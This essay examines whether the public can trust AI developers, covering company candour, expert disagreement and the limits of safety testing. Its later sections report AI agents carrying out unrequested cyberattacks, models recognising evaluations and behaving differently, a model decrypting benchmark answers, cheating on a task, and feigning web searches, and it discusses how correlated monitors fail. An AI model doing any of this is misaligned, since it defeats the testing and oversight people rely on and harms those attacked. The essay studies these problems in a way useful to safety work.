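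Altman had given the reporters many interviews. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he replied in a blog post that called the article "incendiary", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes him as saying that he was not proud of being "conflict averse" or of having handled himself badly in a conflict. Conflict aversion might innocently explain some of the complaints, since a person who hates arguments may tell everyone what they want to hear. But a board whose chief executive misleads it out of politeness still lacks the accurate information it needs.

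Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* observes that Altman excels at assuring people that he is on their side, a theme the profile shared. In his reply, he took care to find common ground with his critics and wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. Either a sincere peacemaker or a skilled manipulator could have written that, so readers can learn little from it about which he is.

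The courts did not settle the question of Altman's sincerity either. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its original non-profit mission. Jury selection began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman* news page. In May the jury decided against Musk because he had sued too late, a conclusion it could reach without deciding whether Altman meant what he said when OpenAI began.

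### The warnings of September 2026

A warning is usually more believable than an assurance when the speaker would rather give good news. But when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own technology was becoming dangerous, many people suspected that they stood to profit from the warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access close to that of employees. He also called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits and for governments to seek a global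 agreement.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how Altman and Amodei called for regulation and for independent tests before release. They made their case in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations.

Critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture, which happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) explains that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley had both made this point repeatedly. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies can accept such a plan more easily because they would give up little, but for the same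 reason their support for it is weaker evidence of their motives.

The timing of the warnings also raised suspicion. Anthropic was about to file for its first public sale of shares, which observers expected to raise about $100 billion. The Associated Press report suggested that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital, and that they also had political goals ahead of the US midterm elections.

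A company that tells investors its product might cause a catastrophe could discourage them from buying shares, but it also tells them that the product is powerful. Global markets fell on the first Monday after the companies endorsed a possible pause. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which covered an earlier essay by Amodei in June, had already predicted accusations of marketing and of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

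Anthropic's answer works well against the charge about timing, because a position a company has held for years is unlikely to be a trick for one share sale. It is less effective against the charge of regulatory capture, because if strict rules would benefit Anthropic now, they would have benefited it in earlier years too.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because a company that pauses can lose its lead. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI would have done otherwise. One of OpenAI's systems had attacked other organisations' computers, and even a company that cared only about money might have paused after that to avoid another scandal.

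Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in lethal weapons. A leader could be sincere about a future danger and still find it more comfortable to discuss than the present effects of the company's products.

The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both claims can be true. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that their own company is unusually careful will naturally favour rules that careful companies find easiest to meet. The essay would probably have read much the same whether Amodei wrote it from conviction, self-interest or both, so a closer reading will not reveal his motive.

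Amodei's critics had interests too. Some businesses use cheap models that anyone can download and adapt, and they feared that a slowdown would lead to restrictions on those models. Few people on either side lack a financial stake, so having one isn't enough reason to dismiss what someone says.

The public can take Amodei's warning seriously without first settling his motives. METR, the independent evaluator, investigated the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and other experts can examine its findings. If the evidence supports his account of the danger, the warning is sound even if he hoped to profit from it. His sincerity matters more when he has evidence that others lack, such as when he says how fast research is advancing inside Anthropic.

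### Keeping promises

Promises are a better test of sincerity than speeches because outsiders can later compare them with what the company did. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

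OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average score was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have had good security that it did not describe because details could help an attacker. Still, most of the companies gave the public no way to check a commitment it had been asked to believe in. OpenAI's high score also shows why one should distinguish a company's conduct from its leader's candour. The company published the most evidence of keeping these promises, but its board had accused its chief executive of not being candid.

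OpenAI did less well with another promise. In July 2023 it announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received this share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. The public could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because only insiders could see how it allocated its computing power.

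Companies also change their promises. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

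Anthropic made a larger change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause regardless of what other companies did, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped.

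This reasoning has some merit, because if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up with more dangerous models. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it could have foreseen that a pause would hurt it most when they were close behind. In Katherine Hawley's view, trustworthy people are cautious about what they promise. By that standard, Anthropic either promised too much at the start or should have kept its promise later despite the disadvantage.

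Anthropic announced the change openly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. Nearly seven months later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown that other companies would join. He would do this if he sincerely believed that pausing alone was useless, but also if Anthropic supported restraint only when its rivals had to accept it too.

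## Can laypeople tell which experts are competent?

Even if outsiders could tell that an expert is sincere, they would still need to know whether the expert is competent. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Judging a doctor's medical knowledge seems to require medical knowledge, and people with that knowledge have less need of a doctor.

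Judging competence is hardest when experts contradict each other, because a layperson cannot believe both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman thinks laypeople can often find evidence about experts in much the same way. John Hardwig, who defended deference to experts, thought a layperson's trust in them is at least partly blind.

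### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence laypeople can consider when judging experts: the experts' arguments, agreement among other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But when two experts disagree, the layperson may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

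Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional licences and work experience. They show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training, so they are worth only as much as those experts' judgement.

To show how interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers need not have lied, and the companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs. Still, knowing who funded a study would give a patient reason to read it differently. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to detect, because every expert a layperson consults may have it. For example, researchers might all exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding.

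Goldman thinks track records may be laypeople's best source of evidence about expertise. Few people now could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see the answer. Laypeople can therefore recognise an astronomer's expertise from a series of correct predictions without learning astronomy. Success is especially convincing when there were countless ways to fail, as with landing a spacecraft on the moon. Experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for people they have trained.

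### When agreement counts

Goldman objects to the seemingly sensible idea that laypeople should side with the majority of experts, because some of those experts may only be repeating what others think, like the followers of a guru.

Suppose that a layperson thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that experts judge such claims correctly 75% of the time. If one expert endorses the claim, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to 75%. A second expert who reaches the same view independently raises it to 90%, and a third to 96%. But if the other experts always repeat the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 75% no matter how many of them there are.

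Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Partial independence is enough for the agreement to count. Suppose the second expert checks the first one's work and endorses 90% of its correct conclusions but only 60% of its mistaken ones. The second endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance from 75% to about 82%.

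A small group of experts can therefore outweigh a larger one. If ten experts endorse the claim but nine of them are copying the tenth, and two others independently reject it, the claim has only a 25% chance of being true.

Laypeople can understand this reasoning and still be unable to apply it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that good scientists routinely depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and drops lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. The healthy amount of dependence varies by specialty, and Levy argues that only someone who knows the specialty well can tell when dependence has become herding.

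### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that a high-school education and access to the web are enough to judge whom to believe on a scientific question.

Elizabeth Anderson says laypeople should assess an expert's knowledge, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", which means answering to other researchers. She ranks knowledge from people with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, to the leaders of the field, whom laypeople can recognise by signs such as major prizes. Conflicts of interest and misleading quotations count against a person's honesty. People act irresponsibly if they avoid peer review, withhold data for no good reason, or repeat a claim after someone has refuted it. In her example, a critic of evolution says that there are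 no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of them leading to modern whales, and the critic repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the critic has not replied to the evidence.

Laypeople should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advises them to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then accept it, even if a few scientists dissent.

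She tried this on climate change, looking only at the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. She soon found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was contributing significantly to warming. She also found a petition against the consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatures. Scientific American had contacted a random sample of 30 signers who said they had doctorates in climate science. One was an active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign.

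This shows that laypeople can sometimes identify competent experts, but climate science was a favourable case because the experts strongly agreed. Anderson also admits that many people don't use the ability she describes. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When the experts called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered them trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same experts called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86% respectively. The participants cared about expertise, but they were more likely to see it in people who agreed with them.

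### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, laypeople have much less evidence about which experts are competent than they do in climate science. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has got a car to start, and people who cannot check an engineer's calculations can still see that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field, laypeople have no such test. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

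Laypeople can still judge a field they can't test directly if a field they can test relies on it. They can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that has neither a visible test of its own nor a link to a field that has one, so only an expert can recognise another expert. He thinks morality and art criticism are likely examples. He also discusses Elijah Millgram's suggestion that high finance was much like an island before the mortgage crash because it was so hard for outsiders to check.

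Nguyen argues that expert advice can still help some people on a cognitive island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. People with fairly good judgement can choose advisers who improve it. But people with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who make it worse, and this can happen even to people who are honest and careful.

Trusting the wrong expert is also a different problem from refusing to trust experts at all. *Misplaced trust in expertise* reports that 76% of US adults had good or high confidence in scientists to act in the public interest in 2016, and 77% did in 2021. Yet false beliefs about Covid-19 vaccines spread widely, often with help from people with real credentials, such as the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier. The paper distinguishes three groups: fake experts, who lack the relevant knowledge; rogue experts, who have it but give unreliable advice;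 and "epistemic trespassers", who pronounce on fields outside their own. It suggests that rogue experts may be the most dangerous, because checking their credentials will not expose them.

An expert can make an honest mistake without being rogue. In the 1870s the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars that turned out to be an illusion, but his report was reasonable by the standards of the time. Percival Lowell used the same observations to argue that aliens had dug irrigation ditches. Trained astronomers of his day knew that his conclusion was unwarranted, but the public would have had to consult them to learn how his claim differed from Schiaparelli's mistake.

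Levy argues that each of Goldman's criteria for identifying experts fails when laypeople most need it. Industry lobbyists can out-debate scientists, both sides can produce people with doctorates, and each side accuses the other of financial bias. Levy thinks people do use Goldman's criteria, but mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will accept the credentials those people endorse. He adds that if a criterion could easily settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it by now.

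That last point explains why famous disputes are hard, but it also implies that the criteria have settled many others. Levy does not recommend believing someone just because they have a title. In a later reply to his critics, he cites the recent takeover of the US Department of Health and Human Services by people who claim expertise but disagree sharply with scientific opinion.

In a 2020 paper on Anderson's criteria, Johnny Brennan thought that people with mistaken opinions need the criteria most and are the least likely to use them well. As a partial remedy, he proposed that laypeople also examine themselves, for example by asking whether they would accept the same credentials from an expert on the other side. Brennan called his optimism "reserved", and in a later exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective he agreed with two critics, Jamie Carlin Watson and Martin Hinton,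 that it should be tempered further. Self-examination could have helped the participants in Kahan's experiment, whose values distorted how they read evidence they already had. It would help less on one of Nguyen's islands, where even an unbiased person has no test to go by.

### The dispute over catastrophic AI risk

Some leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction. LeCun has dismissed such fears and argues that engineers will make AI safe while developing it, as they did with aircraft.

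Listening to experts argue does little to help laypeople tell which of them are competent. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Both sides had answers to the other's points, and the audience vote moved by only a few percentage points. Anderson's test is better at exposing people who don't answer criticism at all. Anyone can notice when a company keeps repeating that its model is safe and ignores published evidence that it isn't.

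Laypeople also can't defer to a consensus, because AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so these figures are a rough guide at best. The respondents' opinions were also not independent, since many AI researchers trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers. LeCun once worked under Hinton, and although his dissent shows that he is not simply a follower, he could still be wrong.

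In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) agrees with Anderson that laypeople should suspend judgement when specialists are divided over the facts. Suspending judgement does not mean assuming the risk is zero. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, another at 0.1%, and a layperson has no reason to favour either. Averaging the two gives about 5%, half the first expert's figure but about fifty times the second's. Averaging is crude, and it would mislead anyone who included cranks among the experts. But when many well-qualified people think a disaster is reasonably likely, a layperson can't be confident that it isn't. The disagreement is therefore fairly good evidence against anyone on either side who claims to be certain, though it does not show how large the risk is.

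Watson also distinguishes disputes over facts from disputes between experts whose fields have different aims. A surgeon may be right that an operation would relieve a patient's pain, but the patient may still prefer to avoid a long recovery and see the grandchildren. Similarly, two AI researchers could agree on a 5% risk and disagree about whether the benefits justify it. Their technical skill gives them no special authority on that question, and laypeople need not suspend judgement about it.

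Credentials help exclude people who know little about AI, but they don't help laypeople choose among the three Turing laureates, who all stand near the top of Anderson's ranking. The laureates also won their prize for building things rather than predicting their effects. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov 2020) argues that experts often cannot transfer their skill even to fields that seem similar, and that novices occasionally outperform them in new circumstances. Foreseeing what AI will do to the world requires knowledge of subjects like computer security, disease and how governments behave, and no degree or licence covers them all. Credentials help more with narrower questions. For instance, a virologist can judge better than most AI engineers whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus.

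Evidence about interests doesn't settle the general dispute, because there are interests on every side. Hinton worked at Google for ten years and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. LeCun spent over a decade at Meta before founding an AI company of his own. Bengio founded a non-profit that develops safer AI, and such organisations find it easier to raise money when donors are worried. Leaving a well-paid job to give a warning is better evidence of sincerity than giving one while selling the product, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct. Evidence about interests is more useful to a layperson judging a company's assurance that its own model is safe. The company has an obvious reason to reach that conclusion, and the cancer drug studies suggest how much this might bias its judgment. Agreement from an expert who did not depend on the company for money or access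 would be stronger evidence.

Track records could help laypeople most, but the easiest ones to check show skill at something other than making AI safe. Levy remarks that anyone can see whether ChatGPT works, even without understanding how. If it works, that is good evidence that its makers can build a chatbot. He also observes that a driver whose new brake pads work well has learned that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a chatbot's good answers don't show users whether its makers left out a safeguard it needed.

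Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score. A year without disaster is consistent with LeCun's view, but also with a 10% chance of disaster over several decades. If disaster did happen, the evidence would come too late to be useful. At least for now, predicting catastrophe seems to be one of Nguyen's cognitive islands, subjects in which people need expertise to recognize the experts.

Laypeople may be able to judge experts' predictions of an AI catastrophe indirectly, by checking their predictions of lesser problems. People who expect a catastrophe usually expect such problems to come first, such as AI systems that hide what they are doing or break into computers without permission. When OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, researchers who had predicted that kind of behaviour gained some credibility, and those who had called it impossible lost some. One incident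 can't show that the first group is right about extinction. A long series of forecasts, with dates and probabilities recorded in advance, would give laypeople a much better basis for deciding whose judgement to trust, though it would not help with a danger that showed no signs until it was too late.

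## Can anyone show in advance that a powerful system is safe?

Even an honest and competent developer can claim only as much safety as the evidence supports. Before release, that evidence has to come from testing the system or reasoning about it. Either can support a modest claim, such as that the system rarely fails. People want much stronger claims about the most powerful systems, because a single failure could be a disaster.

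### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate still standing is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

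Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad reactions is below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

Showing that a failure rate is under one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Three million short chatbot replies are cheap to produce, but three million day-long trials of an AI agent would take more than 8,000 years of running time, divided among however many copies the tester can afford to run. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that answered a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day.

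Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, with the software that helps fly airliners. The best-known target for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Regulators did not apply that target to software faults, because they had no reliable way to estimate how often such faults would cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that software met a target like this. They calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. The target was not absurdly strict, since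 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing made the software less than four times as reliable. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

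A good track record also adds less assurance than one might hope. If a company's methods have produced ten safe systems out of ten, an observer who knew nothing about those methods beforehand should put the chance that the next system will be safe at (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining risk of about 8% is far higher than one in a million, and the estimate assumes that the new system is much like the old ones.

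Mathematical proof can give much greater certainty, but only about a formal description of a system and its surroundings. A programmer can define precisely what it means for a program never to read the wrong part of a computer's memory, and then prove that it never does. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an AI model never to help someone start a war.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for showing that complex software was ultra-reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought this basic message still held nearly 20 years later. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was accurate and whether they could trust the program that checked the results. They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can show,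 which depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody will pay for.

Regulators have sometimes approved systems without this kind of proof. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The A320 then built a good safety record over decades. A lack of proof is therefore not evidence of danger, but the authority did not have that record when it had to decide.

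### Tests that models recognise

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. This assumption fails if testers choose unrealistic cases, as they can with any software. AI models can also often recognise a test and may then behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. When a test and a real conversation were compared at random, the models had rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the study does not show that they think about tests unprompted or act on such thoughts.

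Some models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic tested its ability to find obscure facts on the web, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported similar findings about several Chinese models from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore.

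cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

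Other evidence on that question is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The study was quick, its author called it very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

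Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially. Naming the wrong purpose moved the score in the opposite direction from naming the right one. Some of the poor scores may therefore reflect models that misinterpreted what the testers wanted.

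Developers may not know whether tests make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If models always behaved better in tests, developers could at least treat a good result as an upper limit on how safe a model was. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results were unreliable.

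Suppose a model passes three million tests, recognises 99% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. By the rule of three, they put its failure rate in those situations below one in 10,000, a bound 100 times weaker than the one in a million that the full set seemed to establish. If the model recognised every test, the results would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

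One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations, almost the same share as for genuine ones.

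The method also produced forecasts that the company could check after release. Most predicted rates of misbehaviour fell within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they thought engineers could fix.

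The rule of three still limits realistic tests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Past conversations also cannot show how a model will use abilities or tools that its predecessors lacked. Outsiders can seldom repeat these tests because, as OpenAI notes, often only the companies have the private conversations that make the tests most informative.

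### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where testing cannot reach, developers have to argue that a disaster is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

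P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious error, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, and recalculating the original figure more precisely would do almost nothing to reduce it.

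An error rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

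Doubt about an argument can lower most risk estimates as well as raise them. But when the stated risk is already close to zero, it can go almost no lower, so nearly any allowance for error raises it.

A more serious difficulty is choosing the risk given an error, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the example above, if that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at one in a million. A determined critic could make almost any activity look dangerous by picking a high number. The formula does not settle such disputes, but it shows that someone who claims a tiny risk needs a reason to think the world would probably be safe even if their main argument failed.

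A second argument can supply that reason if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a serious error, have a one in 10,000 chance of both being wrong. The total risk in the example would then fall back to about 1.1 in a million.

### The collider reviews

Physicists had to make arguments of this kind before they switched on two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole, or a form of "strange" matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Nobody could test for this safely, because a single failure would have destroyed the planet.

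The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can reach, without destroying them. An analysis that was a key part of RHIC's safety report used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. According to Ord and colleagues, the analysis needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

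The argument had a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. The flaw was harmless, but RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed it.

The LHC's reviewers built a stronger case by adding arguments that would hold if earlier ones failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first gave reasons to think that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a black hole should keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left dangerous ones inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have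 destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see today.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it enough. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive would then have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at an Oxford conference, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support, whatever the physics.

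The LHC has since run without destroying anything, but that hardly tests the competing estimates. Fifteen harmless years alone would only rule out an annual risk above about 18%. The physicists' reasoning, which drew on billions of years of similar natural collisions and on established theory, is much better evidence than the LHC's record. AI developers have no comparable natural history to draw on, and no established theory that predicts what a new model will do.

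The debate about AI, however, does not depend on tiny probabilities. Critics of this kind of reasoning worry that counting tiny risks of huge disasters could rule out almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the risks people claim for AI are far from tiny. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. As with AI, there were no large statistical trials to support the warnings, and NASA still had to choose whether to launch. Ord's formula makes little difference to an estimate of 10%, so it matters mainly for developers who say the danger from their own system is remote.

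### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries write a document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. Engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of service.

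A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can examine. For a nuclear reactor, the top claim might be that a dangerous release of radiation is extremely unlikely. One smaller claim could be that software will shut the reactor down in an emergency, supported by tests. Another could be that a separate mechanism will shut it down if the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines told nuclear engineers never to assume that such software would fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies. A designer who needed a lower risk had to add other protection.

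If two protections each fail once in 10,000 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one emergency in 100 million. But in experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle. AI safeguards may have the same weakness. A company that uses one model to watch another cannot simply multiply their failure rates, because an input that gets past the first may well get past the second.

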